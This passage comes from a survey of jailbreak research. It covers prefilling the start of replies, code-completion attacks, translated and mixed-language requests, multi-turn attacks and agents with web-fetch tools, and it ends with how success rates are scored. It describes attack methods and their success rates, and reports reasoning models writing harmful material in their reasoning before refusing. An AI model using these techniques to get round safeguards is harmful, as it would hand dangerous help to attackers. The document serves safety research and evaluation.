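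The researchers began with the Llama 2 base model, which gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When they started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate dropped to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma 7B, a Google model, it dropped from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining had already taught these models how a refusal continues, so safety training could produce good scores by making the first few words of a refusal likely.

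To find out whether it had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model one token at a time. They took a harmful answer y to each request x, written by a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that someone had retrained to comply. At each position k, both models received the request and the answer so far, and the researchers measured how much their predictions for the next token differed:

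$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and "aligned" refers to the chat model. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models make identical predictions. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, it was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones.

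This comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. The chat model has also learned to converse, and two models reading the same half-finished answer tend to agree on the next word anyway. Prefilling is a better test because it measures what the model goes on to write. Llama 2's chat model gave no harmful answers to the 330 requests when it wrote the whole reply itself. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens. The rate barely rose after 20 tokens, so the model kept some resistance however much of the answer it received.

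Qi and colleagues also explain why ordinary training would leave this gap. The example replies that people write don't start to comply and then switch to refusing. Training with rewards scores the model's own replies, and a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never gets far enough into a harmful answer to be penalized for continuing.

### An example with invented probabilities

The tomato model makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose that it opens its reply with either "Sure" or "Sorry", and that after "Sure" it either gives gardening advice or turns back and declines. All the probabilities here are invented:

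| | Base model | Trained to refuse | Also trained to turn back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with "Sure" | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gives advice after "Sure" | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Gives advice when it writes the whole reply | 0.784 | 0.0095 | 0.0005 |
| Gives advice when someone else writes "Sure" | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The third row is the product of the first two. Refusal training cut the chance of advice from 78% to under 1%, so a tester who only asks questions would almost never get advice about tomatoes. If somebody else writes "Sure" for the model, the chance rises to 95%.

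With natural logarithms, the divergence between the refusing model and the base model at the first position is

$$0.99\log\frac{0.99}{0.20} + 0.01\log\frac{0.01}{0.80} \approx 1.54$$

and at the second position, after "Sure", it is

$$0.95\log\frac{0.95}{0.98} + 0.05\log\frac{0.05}{0.02} \approx 0.016$$

Nearly all the difference is in the first word, as it was in the measurements on Llama 2 and Gemma. The model in the last column has a divergence of about 3.5 at the second position, because it has learned to do something there that the base model rarely does.

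### Training a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues tried to produce such a model. They wrote 256 training examples, each with a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and then a refusal r. The result reads oddly, since the refusal can interrupt the answer in the middle of a sentence. In half the training cases k was zero, which is an ordinary refusal, and in the other half it was a random number from 1 to 100. Training minimised

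$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big], \qquad \alpha = 0.2$$

where x′ is a harmless request and y′ is the reply that the original model gave to it. The second term keeps ordinary answers as they were.

| Tokens of a harmful answer supplied | Original Llama 2 chat | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|
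| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The training also helped against attacks it had not included. On the same 330 requests, the success rate of strings found by computer search fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The success rate of an attack that varies how randomly the model picks its words fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. The model's general usefulness declined slightly. A judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 51.8% of the time before the training and 49.5% afterward.

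Retraining experiments give further evidence that refusals depend on the first few tokens of an answer. When the researchers trained Llama 2's chat model on 100 harmful examples, its predictions changed most at those tokens, and the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates. In another run, they heavily penalised changes to the first five tokens and only lightly penalised changes to later ones, and the final rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary retraining. Training on a harmless dataset of database queries also raised the rate, from 1.5% to 15.4%. Code Llama's extra training could have weakened its refusals in the same way.

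More recent training methods also affect later parts of the reply, with uneven results. The staged method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method. The method in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) lowered the average success rate of prefilling on five models from 49.6% to 21.7%. The rate was 5.5% or less for three of them, so the other two must have averaged at least 46%.

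### One weakness or two

CodeAttack combines an unusual kind of input with pressure to continue a text. If both exploit the same weakness, changing one while keeping the other fixed should make little difference.

Several experiments keep the code but vary the pressure on the model. In the comment-for-list test, removing the blank cut the success rate on Claude 1 by more than half. *CodeMimicry* (Liang, Huang and Chen, 2026) kept the same unfinished code and varied the accompanying instruction. On GPT-4o, the success rate was 90% with the full instruction, 72% with a reworded version, 32% without the part that forbade refusals, and 36% with no instruction. The code alone was enough for about a third of the requests, and most of the remaining success depended on telling the model how to respond, which is the kind of pressure that competing objectives describes.

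Other experiments keep the pressure on the model the same and change the form of the input. All three versions of CodeAttack ask the model to complete a program, yet their success rate against GPT-4 ranged from 22% to 80% depending on how the program stored the request. The retraining test by Ding and colleagues also suggests that form has an effect separate from pressure, since refusals learned on code carried over to tables but hardly to stories.

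Prefilling studies support the same conclusion. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) compared 23 styles of opening and found that those written as code generally did poorly. Code evidently adds little once an answer has begun, but the code openings also lowered scores on ordinary mathematics problems, so they may just have been awkward to continue.

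On this evidence, code and continuation are two weaknesses that reinforce each other. The work on opening tokens suggests that this may happen because a reply to a half-written program naturally starts with more code, which takes the model past the point where refusals usually begin before it has written anything harmful. If so, training a model to refuse partway through a reply should also protect it against code prompts. However, Qi and colleagues didn't test code prompts, and none of these experiments puts the same requests into both code and prose, each with and without a blank to fill in.

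### Newer models

The original CodeAttack template is much less effective than it was. Liang and colleagues tested it on eight models from 2024 and 2025, and it succeeded on 28% of requests on average. The rate was 62% on Llama 3.1 70B, 20% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6% on the chat version of GPT-5 and 4% on Claude Sonnet 4. Such figures depend heavily on the test, since Luo and Han reported 24% for CodeAttack on Claude Sonnet 4. CipherChat averaged 15%, mostly because it succeeded 78% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

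Attacks that use code still work when the attacker adapts the code. In Liang and colleagues' own method, another model writes a new piece of unfinished code for each request and revises it after a failure. With up to five tries, the method succeeded on 96% of requests on average, and on 90% of those to Claude Sonnet 4. On a second set of requests, the average was similar, but the rate for Claude Sonnet 4 was 74%. The developers seem to have blocked one template, or prompts that resemble it, without teaching the models to refuse harmful requests in code generally.

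Struppek and colleagues ran the broadest test of prefilling, on 50 open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). They used 179 requests, mostly about weapons capable of mass casualties, and counted a success only when two judge models both rated the reply as substantial help. With the single best style of opening and five tries, success ranged from 74% on GLM-4.7 to over 90% on several other recent models. With all 23 styles, it came close to 100% on nearly every model. Repeated attempts explain part of that success, since DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests when the researchers made each request 115 times with no opening. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones.

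In their tests across six recent models, a general phrase of agreement succeeded on just 19.6% of requests, while an agreement that named the topic succeeded on 47.1%. These results fit poorly with the idea that refusal depends only on the opening words, because the general phrase should then have done nearly as well. The models apparently can still refuse after starting to agree, but are less likely to do so when the opening names the topic.

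Models that reason before they answer are harder to jailbreak by writing the start of their output, but this protection depends on the reasoning. When the researchers wrote the start of the reasoning for OpenAI's larger open model, GPT-OSS 120B, it usually explained why it could not help and then refused. At least one of the 23 styles succeeded on only 25% of requests. When the researchers made the model skip its reasoning and wrote the start of its answer instead, the figure was at least 99%. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next Thinking resisted more than most models, but at least one style still succeeded on 75% of requests. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) likewise found that writing the start of the reply multiplied success rates by 3.4 on average across models with and without reasoning.

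Several of the other reasoning models produced the harmful material in their reasoning, then often refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues count this as a successful attack, because the harmful material was usually well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code. The refusals suggest that the models could still recognise the request as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that internal signs of harm became clearer as a harmful answer went on, but that they showed up mainly when the researchers inserted the markers that normally open a reply, and much less in the words of the answer. A model that refuses only when it starts its final answer would fit that pattern.

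### Whether users can still begin the answer

Companies that run their own models can decide whether to allow prefilling, in which a developer writes the start of the model's reply. Prefilling has ordinary uses, such as making a model reply in a fixed format, and Anthropic's developer documentation still describes it as a way to constrain part of a response. In January 2026, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* listed Gemini and Claude among the services that allowed it. The paper also named DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral as offering a related feature for filling in the middle of a text.

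Anthropic has since withdrawn prefilling from its newer models. According to an April change notice from the software company Agno, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it. A developer's post in Japanese, *Bedrock (Claude 4.6) 環境における pre-fill 廃止と代替手段の整理* (2026), describes code that worked with Sonnet 4.5 but failed with an error after a switch to Sonnet 4.6. A user can still ask the model to open with particular words, but the model writes those words itself and can refuse. Developers of open-weight models cannot withdraw prefilling, because whoever runs the model controls every token it receives.

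## Experiments with translated and mixed-language requests

Translating a request changes its form without giving the model any text to complete, so it tests mismatched generalization fairly cleanly, as in the example of the tomato model and Welsh. The size of the effect depends on the language, the model and, to a surprising degree, how researchers count successes.

### How researchers rank languages

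If mismatched generalization is the right explanation, refusals should carry over worst to languages that safety training hardly covered. Since most training data is private, researchers estimate how much text a model saw in each language from public collections such as Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that many developers draw on for pretraining. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, use these levels:

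| Resource level | Share of Common Crawl | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High | over 1% | Russian, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese |
| Medium | 0.1% to 1% | Arabic, Korean, Thai, Hindi |
| Low | under 0.1% | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese, Tamil |

Some languages are far below the lowest cut-off. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) gives shares of 0.0095% each for Afrikaans and Swahili, 0.0011% for Zulu and 0.0007% for Xhosa.

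The levels reflect how much text a language has on the web, which is a poor guide to how many people speak it. Bengali counts as low-resource although it has about 285 million native speakers. The levels also vary between studies. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) follows a 2020 classification by Joshi and colleagues, which is based on labelled data as well as raw text. That classification puts Bengali in the middle group and Hindi in the top one, each a level higher than in the table, so an average for "low-resource languages" may cover quite different languages in different studies.

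### From an English request to a judged answer

Yong and colleagues used Google Translate to put the 520 harmful English requests in AdvBench, a public collection, into 12 other languages. They sent the translations to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, without adding anything to persuade it, and used Google Translate to turn the replies back into English. People then labelled each reply as a harmful answer, a refusal or unclear. If the tomato model received the balcony question in Welsh, gardening advice would count as a success for the attacker, while a reply that only translated the question into English would be unclear.

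These are the results for eight of the languages and for the original English, in per cent:

| Language | Level | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | low | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 |
| Scots Gaelic | low | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 |
| Hmong | low | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 |
| Guarani | low | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 |
| Bengali | medium | 13.3 | 80.8 | 6.0 |
| Thai | medium | 10.4 | 86.0 | 3.7 |
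| Hindi | high | 6.5 | 91.9 | 1.5 |
| Italian | high | 0.6 | 99.2 | 0.2 |
| English | high | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-4 refused fewer requests in Hmong than in any other language, but it gave harmful answers more often in Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Two thirds of its Hmong replies were unclear. It repeated phrases, explained a sensitive word without helping, or misread the request, for example by taking a computer "script" to mean a theatre script. Poor comprehension limited the attack's success, as it did with Base64 on GPT-3.5, so the most dangerous languages for GPT-4 were those it could read but seldom refused requests in.

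Yong and colleagues found many of the harmful answers coherent and on topic, but less detailed than GPT-4's English answers to AIM, a popular role-play prompt. AIM succeeded on 55.8% of the requests. They class the failure as mismatched generalization. They say their experiment shows how translation gets past the safeguards but doesn't explain why, since OpenAI has not disclosed how GPT-4 learned these languages.

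### Counting a success in any language

The best-known result of the paper is a success rate of 79%, although no single language got above 53.1%. For the higher figure, Yong and colleagues counted a request as lost if GPT-4 answered it in any of the four low-resource languages. This corresponds to an attacker who tries all four and keeps whatever works. If success in one language were independent of success in the others, the combined rate would be

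$$1-(1-0.531)(1-0.431)(1-0.289)(1-0.160)\approx 0.84$$

The actual rate, 79.0%, is a little below this. If the other three languages had worked only on requests that also worked in Zulu, the rate would have been 53.1%. An attacker who picked one of the four languages at random and tried once would have succeeded 35% of the time.

The same rule raises the average rate for the four medium-resource languages from 8% to 22%, and for the four high-resource languages other than English from 3% to 11%. Low-resource languages have the highest rate by either count. But their 79% comes from four tries and the 1% for English from one, so the two are not directly comparable. Repeating a request also raises the success rate in English, as Luo and Han found with plain requests to GPT-4o.

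### Attackers and ordinary speakers

Deng and colleagues distinguished people who use another language to get around the safeguards from people who simply write in their own. They built MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests that native speakers translated from English into nine languages, three at each resource level. To imitate ordinary users, the researchers sent the translated request alone. To imitate attackers, they put the English text of AIM in front of it. GPT-4 judged the replies after machine translation into English, having agreed closely with human judges in a pilot study. The rates of unsafe replies were, in per cent:

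| Language of the request | GPT-3.5 Turbo, alone | GPT-4, alone | GPT-3.5 Turbo, with AIM | GPT-4, with AIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6 | 1.0 | 72.1 | 28.3 |
| High-resource | 4.3 | 3.6 | 81.9 | 40.2 |
| Medium-resource | 11.3 | 4.1 | 81.5 | 37.1 |
| Low-resource | 14.9 | 10.2 | 79.4 | 44.8 |

For requests sent alone, the average rate roughly triples from high-resource to low-resource languages, but individual languages vary a lot. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 28.3% in Bengali but 7.9% in Swahili, the same as in Vietnamese, a high-resource language. The amount of web text in a language therefore only roughly predicts how well a model refuses requests in it.

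With AIM, a language's resource level made little difference, probably because the role-play prompt accounted for most of the attack's success. When the researchers translated AIM as well, the average rate of unsafe output on GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 80.9% to 58.7%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model no longer fully understood the instructions meant to mislead it.

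The two 2023 studies used the same version of GPT-4 and largely agree where their languages overlap. For plain requests in Bengali, Deng and colleagues report a rate of 12.7% and Yong and colleagues 13.3%, even though they used different requests and translators. The gap between one paper's average of 10% and the other's headline figure of 79% therefore comes mostly from which languages they chose and how they counted.

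The harm to ordinary speakers and the advantage to attackers also need to be measured differently. An attacker can choose the language, add a jailbreak and translate the answer, so the relevant figure is the best result in any language. With the AIM jailbreak, this was 99.4% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 79.1% on GPT-4. The attacker doesn't need to know the language, since machine translation worked slightly better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than native speakers' versions (11.2% against 10.2%). A Bengali speaker hasn't chosen Bengali for its weak safeguards, so the relevant figure for them is the rate in Bengali without a jailbreak. If a model writes nonsense in Hmong, an attacker can switch to Zulu, but a Hmong speaker is left without a useful answer.

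MultiJail is a better test of attacks than of ordinary use, because 300 of its requests came from sessions in which people tried to provoke a model into harmful replies. A distressed person might well ask one of the paper's example questions, about self-harm, but many real dangers don't resemble forbidden requests. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, cites a case in which a model writing in Hausa presented toxic local products as safe for people. An attack success rate would not include such a failure, because nobody had tried to jailbreak the model.

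Some evidence in Deng and colleagues' paper suggests that training in a language improves safety in that language. SeaLLM-v2, a model built for Southeast Asia, gave unsafe replies to 2.9% of the requests in Vietnamese, 4.4% in Thai and 6.0% in Javanese, less than GPT-3.5 Turbo in all three. In Swahili and Bengali, which its developers had not focused on, the rates were 30.5% and 26.0%, and about 60% of its replies in each were unusable. The researchers also retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 500 examples across MultiJail's ten languages, and its average rate of unsafe replies to plain requests fell from 10.2% to about 4%. They tested it only in those ten languages, so the result doesn't show whether the refusals would extend to other languages.

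### Translation combined with other jailbreaks

Newer commercial models are much harder to jailbreak by translation alone. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested six models in ten languages. On the 200 HarmBench requests, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe replies was between 3% and 8% in every language. Claude Sonnet 4's was between 1.5% and 6%, and English was among its worst languages. On AdvBench, GPT-4o gave unsafe replies to 0.8% of the requests in Bengali, compared with the 13.3% Yong and colleagues had measured on GPT-4 two years earlier. The comparison is inexact because a model judged the replies in the newer study. The open-weight models still had a wide gap between languages. The smallest Llama 3.1 model's rate was 6% in English and 54% in Bengali.

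Atil and colleagues then added two jailbreaks. One rewrites the request as an expression in formal logic and presents it as an exercise in semantics. The other is a fixed template that forbids the usual opening words of a refusal and adds a string of characters found by computer search. Averaged over the six models, the rates of unsafe replies on HarmBench were, in per cent:

| Language | Plain request | Logic | Template |
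|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.2 | 57.8 | 59.3 |
| Bengali | 26.9 | 42.1 | 71.4 |
| Swahili | 24.3 | 39.3 | 67.8 |
| Telugu | 31.5 | 29.0 | 54.2 |

The researchers conclude that high-resource languages are safer for plain requests but can be more vulnerable to jailbreaks, perhaps because models understand the tricks better in those languages. The logic results fit this conclusion well, since English goes from the safest language in the table to the least safe when plain requests are rewritten as logical expressions. The cause is somewhat uncertain, because replacing the names in the expressions with synonyms often changed the success rate considerably.

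The effect of language on the template's success depended on the model. The larger Qwen2.5 model had little protection against the template, which succeeded on 99.5% of requests in English and 71% in Telugu, as one would expect if the model simply read English better. The two commercial models gave fewer unsafe replies in English. GPT-4o gave them to 15% of requests in English and 82% in Bengali, and Claude Sonnet 4 to none in English, 44% in Turkish and 47.5% in Swahili. Their developers may have trained them to resist such templates mainly in English. If so, tests that use translated requests without the template would miss almost all of the gap.

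The defences also had uneven effects. One was an added instruction, adapted from a method in which a model checks its own output for harm. It cut the template's success on GPT-4o from 15% to 0.5% in English, but only from 82% to 25% in Bengali. On the smaller Qwen2.5 model, it raised the rate of unsafe replies to plain English requests from 11.5% to 27.5%.

The other defence was a small classifier that flags bad replies. Atil and colleagues trained it only on one model's replies to plain requests. On replies to the logic jailbreak, the best version still caught 99% of the bad ones, and 78% of the replies it flagged were bad. On other models' replies to plain requests, only 55% of the replies it flagged were bad, so a filter of this kind would block many harmless answers.

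### Conversations in four African languages

An attacker can also spread a request over several messages, none of which looks harmful by itself. A user of the tomato model might ask about sunny balconies, then about fruit that grows well in the sun, and finally about watering the red kind. Marx and Dunaiski tested such multi-turn conversations in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu on seven commercial models, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok.

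The researchers first sent single translated requests from MultiJail. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful replies more than 10% of the time, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. The researchers cite a rate of 83.5% for Swahili in the 2023 study as evidence that safeguards have improved, but that rate is for requests with the AIM jailbreak prompt in front. Without AIM, the Swahili rate was 7.9%, lower than DeepSeek-V3's. The Zulu results are better evidence of improvement, since GPT-4's rate in 2023 was 53.1%, though on different requests. The new test was also small, with only 47 requests left after a check on the translations.

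For the longer attacks, Marx and Dunaiski took 55 conversations with which people had already jailbroken models in English. They sent each one as a fixed script, translated by machine. Then they asked native speakers to correct the opening message and carry on the conversation themselves, adapting to what the model wrote. These were the shares of conversations that produced harmful content:

| Language | Fixed script | Human testers |
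|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| Zulu | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| Xhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% |

With fixed scripts, every translation succeeded less often than the English original. Xhosa and Zulu also produced more irrelevant or garbled replies, so the lower success rates probably reflect poor translation more than strong refusals. Someone able to jailbreak a model through conversation in English would gain little or nothing by switching to any of these languages.

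Human testers raised the average from 59.8% to 75.8%. The English rate rose by 15 points with no translation involved, more than the rate for Xhosa or Zulu, so the testers' ability to adapt to the model's replies must explain a good part of the rise, although Marx and Dunaiski call translation quality the critical factor. The testers also worked with only three models, while the averages for the fixed scripts appear to cover all seven, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant. The 75.8% figure also seems to give more weight to languages with more conversations, since a simple average of the five human rates is 72.1%.

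Success rates varied greatly between testers. In Zulu they ranged from 29% to 79%, and one person did all the testing in Swahili. The study is decent evidence that fluent, persistent attackers could jailbreak these models in several languages, but it doesn't support a precise ranking of the languages.

### Mixing languages in one prompt

Code-switching means using two or more languages together, as in "Can I grow tomates en el balcón?" Many bilingual people talk this way every day. In an attack, it combines translation with rewording, because a word that signals a harmful request may appear in a language where the model is less sensitive to it. One of ReNeLLM's six kinds of rewording already did this on a small scale by translating a word or two.

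Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, generated prompts that combined up to ten languages and tested them on ten models. They report 46.7% more successful attacks than with the same kind of request in English, and better results than earlier multilingual methods. The 46.7% is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise in the success rate from 10% to 14.7% or from 50% to 73.4%. They also found that safety was related to how much text exists in the languages used, so the choice of languages matters as well as the mixing.

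Lemofouet and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Song and colleagues, in which mixed-language prompts had absolute success rates of 67.2% on GPT-3.5 and 40.3% on GPT-4. A program translated pieces of each request into different languages at random and put them back together. Hardly anybody writes like that, so these rates mainly concern attackers. Lemofouet and colleagues point out that code-switching is normal in much of Africa, so a weakness in handling it could also affect people who aren't attempting a jailbreak. To measure that effect, researchers would need prompts that mix languages the way speakers do.

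### When the model can fetch a web page

In all of these experiments, the model could only write. An agent is a model that can also use tools, and it has more than one chance to stop a harmful request. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, examined two of these chances separately. They gave ten models a tool for fetching web pages and told them to consider whether each request was appropriate before using it. The user then made a harmful request and supplied the address of a page that would directly help with it. A model could decline to fetch the page, or fetch it and then refuse to help. The chance of a harmful answer through this route is

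$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{fetch}) \times P(\text{harmful answer} \mid \text{fetch})$$

The researchers translated 296 requests into six languages but kept the pages in English. On average, the models fetched the page for 46.9% of the English requests and 67.4% of the others. Harm after fetching changed in different directions for different models. "Lower-resource" here means Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, all figures are in per cent, and the open-weight models are grouped by their number of weights in billions:

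| Models | Fetched: English | Fetched: Chinese, Hindi | Fetched: lower-resource | Harm after fetching: English | Harm after fetching: Chinese, Hindi | Harm after fetching: lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, 3–14 | 61.7 | 75.6 | 92.1 | 64.3 | 58.4 | 52.7 |
| Open-weight, 27–31 | 33.1 | 41.0 | 39.9 | 56.0 | 64.2 | 62.8 |
| Closed | 39.1 | 43.7 | 70.9 | 46.5 | 67.2 | 60.7 |

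Switching from English weakened both safeguards in the four closed models, which are versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. GPT-4.1 fetched the page for 46.3% of the English requests and gave harmful answers in 46.7% of those cases, for a combined rate of about 22%. For Igbo requests, the two rates were 88.5% and 69.8%, for a combined rate of about 62%.

Nawal and colleagues also sent harmless requests for summaries, to check whether models simply use tools more freely in Igbo. The closed models fetched the page for about 95% of these requests in both languages, but their rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo, so they were worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Igbo. Mistranslation seems to account for only a small part of the rise. Across all ten models, the rise shrank from 27.5 to 23.3 points when the researchers kept only the Igbo requests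 that passed their strictest check. The effect also appeared when the requests supplied no address and the closed models had to decide whether to look something up. They did so for 14.9% of harmful requests in English and between 23.9% and 57.9% in the other languages.

Another part of the experiment bears on whether a model fails to recognise a request or recognises it and answers anyway. Nawal and colleagues kept the request in English, translated the page, and told the model to answer either in English or in the page's language. Among requests where the closed models fetched the page both times, harmful answers rose from 50.3% to 57.4% when the answer had to be in the page's language. The rise was 12.3 points for Chinese and Hindi but only 1.4 points, within the margin of error, for Igbo and Swahili. About half of the answers that became harmful had been refusals in English. The request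 was the same English text in both cases, so failure to understand it cannot explain the change. For these models, refusal seems to depend partly on the language of the answer. Translating the page without changing the language of the answer had no consistent effect.

The smaller open-weight models' harm rate after fetching fell in lower-resource languages, probably because they understood fewer of the requests rather than because they were better protected. When Nawal and colleagues asked these models to state in English what each request was for, the models succeeded for 99.2% of the English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in the four lower-resource languages. The researchers then had another model sort the harmless answers by type. When the smaller models had to answer in Igbo or Swahili, only 17.9% of their harmless answers were real refusals, while 79.2% either cited trouble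 with the language or weren't useful. For the closed models, 77% to 91% were refusals, depending on the language. Nobody checked this sorting by hand, and no native speakers of Igbo, Swahili, Lao or Haitian Creole checked the harm ratings. The fetching rates don't need such a check because the tool records every call.

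## Studies of what the success rates measure

Nearly every figure in the multilingual experiments, except Nawal and colleagues' fetching rates, depends on how a person or a model classified a written answer. How the answers are classified can change a result more than changing the language does.

### One model at 100% and at 2%

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, has two very different records in Yoruba, a West African language. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, sent it harmful requests in Yoruba translation and report a success rate of 100%. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, did much the same and got 2% on one set of requests and 24% on another. The studies differ at almost every step:

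| | Study reporting 100% | Study reporting 2% and 24% |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 385 from AdvBench | 50 standard and 25 contextual ones from HarmBench |
| Translator | Google Translate | NLLB-200, an open model |
| Answers put into English before judging | yes | no such step mentioned |
| Judge | WildGuard | Llama Guard 3, smallest version |
| What counts as a success | any answer the judge does not class as a refusal | any answer the judge classes as unsafe |

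(A contextual request comes with a passage of background text.)

The last row matters a great deal when a model understands a language poorly. Suppose the tomato model gets the balcony question in Yoruba and replies that balconies are pleasant in the evening. This is a success under the first rule, because the model did not refuse, but a failure under the second, because it gave no gardening advice. Ifebi and colleagues excluded incoherent answers, but their filter checked only language, length and valid characters, so a fluent reply to the wrong question would pass. Such replies may be common, since *The Language Barrier* (2024) reports that GPT-4's answers to harmful requests were more often harmful, but also less relevant, in lower-resource languages than in others.

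Yong and colleagues sorted GPT-4's answers into harmful, refused and unclear, which makes it possible to apply both rules to the same answers:

| Language | Any answer but a refusal | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hmong | 95.4% | 28.9% |
| Zulu | 82.9% | 53.1% |
| Guarani | 81.7% | 16.0% |
| Scots Gaelic | 54.8% | 43.1% |
| English | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The choice of rule makes no difference in English but changes the result by 66 points in Hmong. It also changes the order of the languages. Guarani looks much less safe than Scots Gaelic under the first rule and much safer under the second.

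The two Yoruba results may therefore both be roughly right, since Llama could refuse almost none of the requests and still seldom write anything harmful. But the counting rule probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the requests, translators and judges differ too. Machine translation into English may make a garbled refusal unrecognizable, which would raise the first figure. The second figure could also be lower because a small classifier may miss harm in a language it handles poorly.

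Gaikwad's figures also rest on very few answers. The 2% is one answer in 50, and the 24% is six in 25, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.5% to 43.4%. No Yoruba speaker checked those six. Results for Qwen2.5 allow a comparison with fewer differences between studies. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) used WildGuard as the judge and found that the 14-billion-weight version complied with 61.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba. Ifebi and colleagues, using the same judge, report 75% for the 7-billion version. Although the models differ in size, these figures are far closer than the two for Llama.

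Gaikwad's experiment mainly tested whether an English benchmark misses harm in other languages, and it took about two hours on a laptop. Llama gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English, but 35 of its 375 answers (9.3%) were unsafe when the same requests were made in five other languages. Gaikwad reports that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference (p = 0.0013), though the significance test treats five translations of one request as separate requests. Gaikwad left out another 25 requests, which concerned copyright, because they measured ability instead of safety. The model reproduced English song lyrics when asked but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, so its answers looked safer in the language it knew less well.

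Comparing Gaikwad's 9.3% with the 79% that Yong and colleagues reported for GPT-4 reveals little about progress, although Gaikwad suggests that two more years of safety training explain the drop. Yong and colleagues counted an attack on a request as successful if it worked in any of four languages. By that rule, Gaikwad's rate would be between 13% and 47%, depending on how often the same requests got unsafe answers in different languages. The two studies also used different models, requests and judges.

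### Scoring how useful an answer is

A yes-or-no verdict gives a vague answer the same weight as a detailed one. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, proposed a graded score instead. A judge model decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

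$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. If the tomato model says only that plants need care, a judge might give it 1 for specificity and 3 for conviction. These become 0 and 0.5, and the score is 0.25. A full planting schedule could score 1. A count of non-refusals would treat the two answers alike.

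The researchers used this score to test whether jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. This is hard to tell with an ordinary chat model, because a low score may come from partial refusal. They therefore also tried the jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose developer had trained it to comply with almost any request. Dolphin answers without a jailbreak, so if adding one lowers its score, the jailbreak has made the answer worse. Many jailbreaks did lower its score, and those best at getting past refusals tended to lower it most. GPT-4o also did worse on ordinary exam questions when the researchers put them in jailbreak prompts.

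This is a serious problem for success rates that count only whether the model stopped refusing, as Wei and colleagues' did. The attacks with the highest rates may leave the model least able to help. The graded score also has limits, because a convincing answer can be wrong, and an average of 0.25 could mean that one answer in four was complete or that every answer lacked detail.

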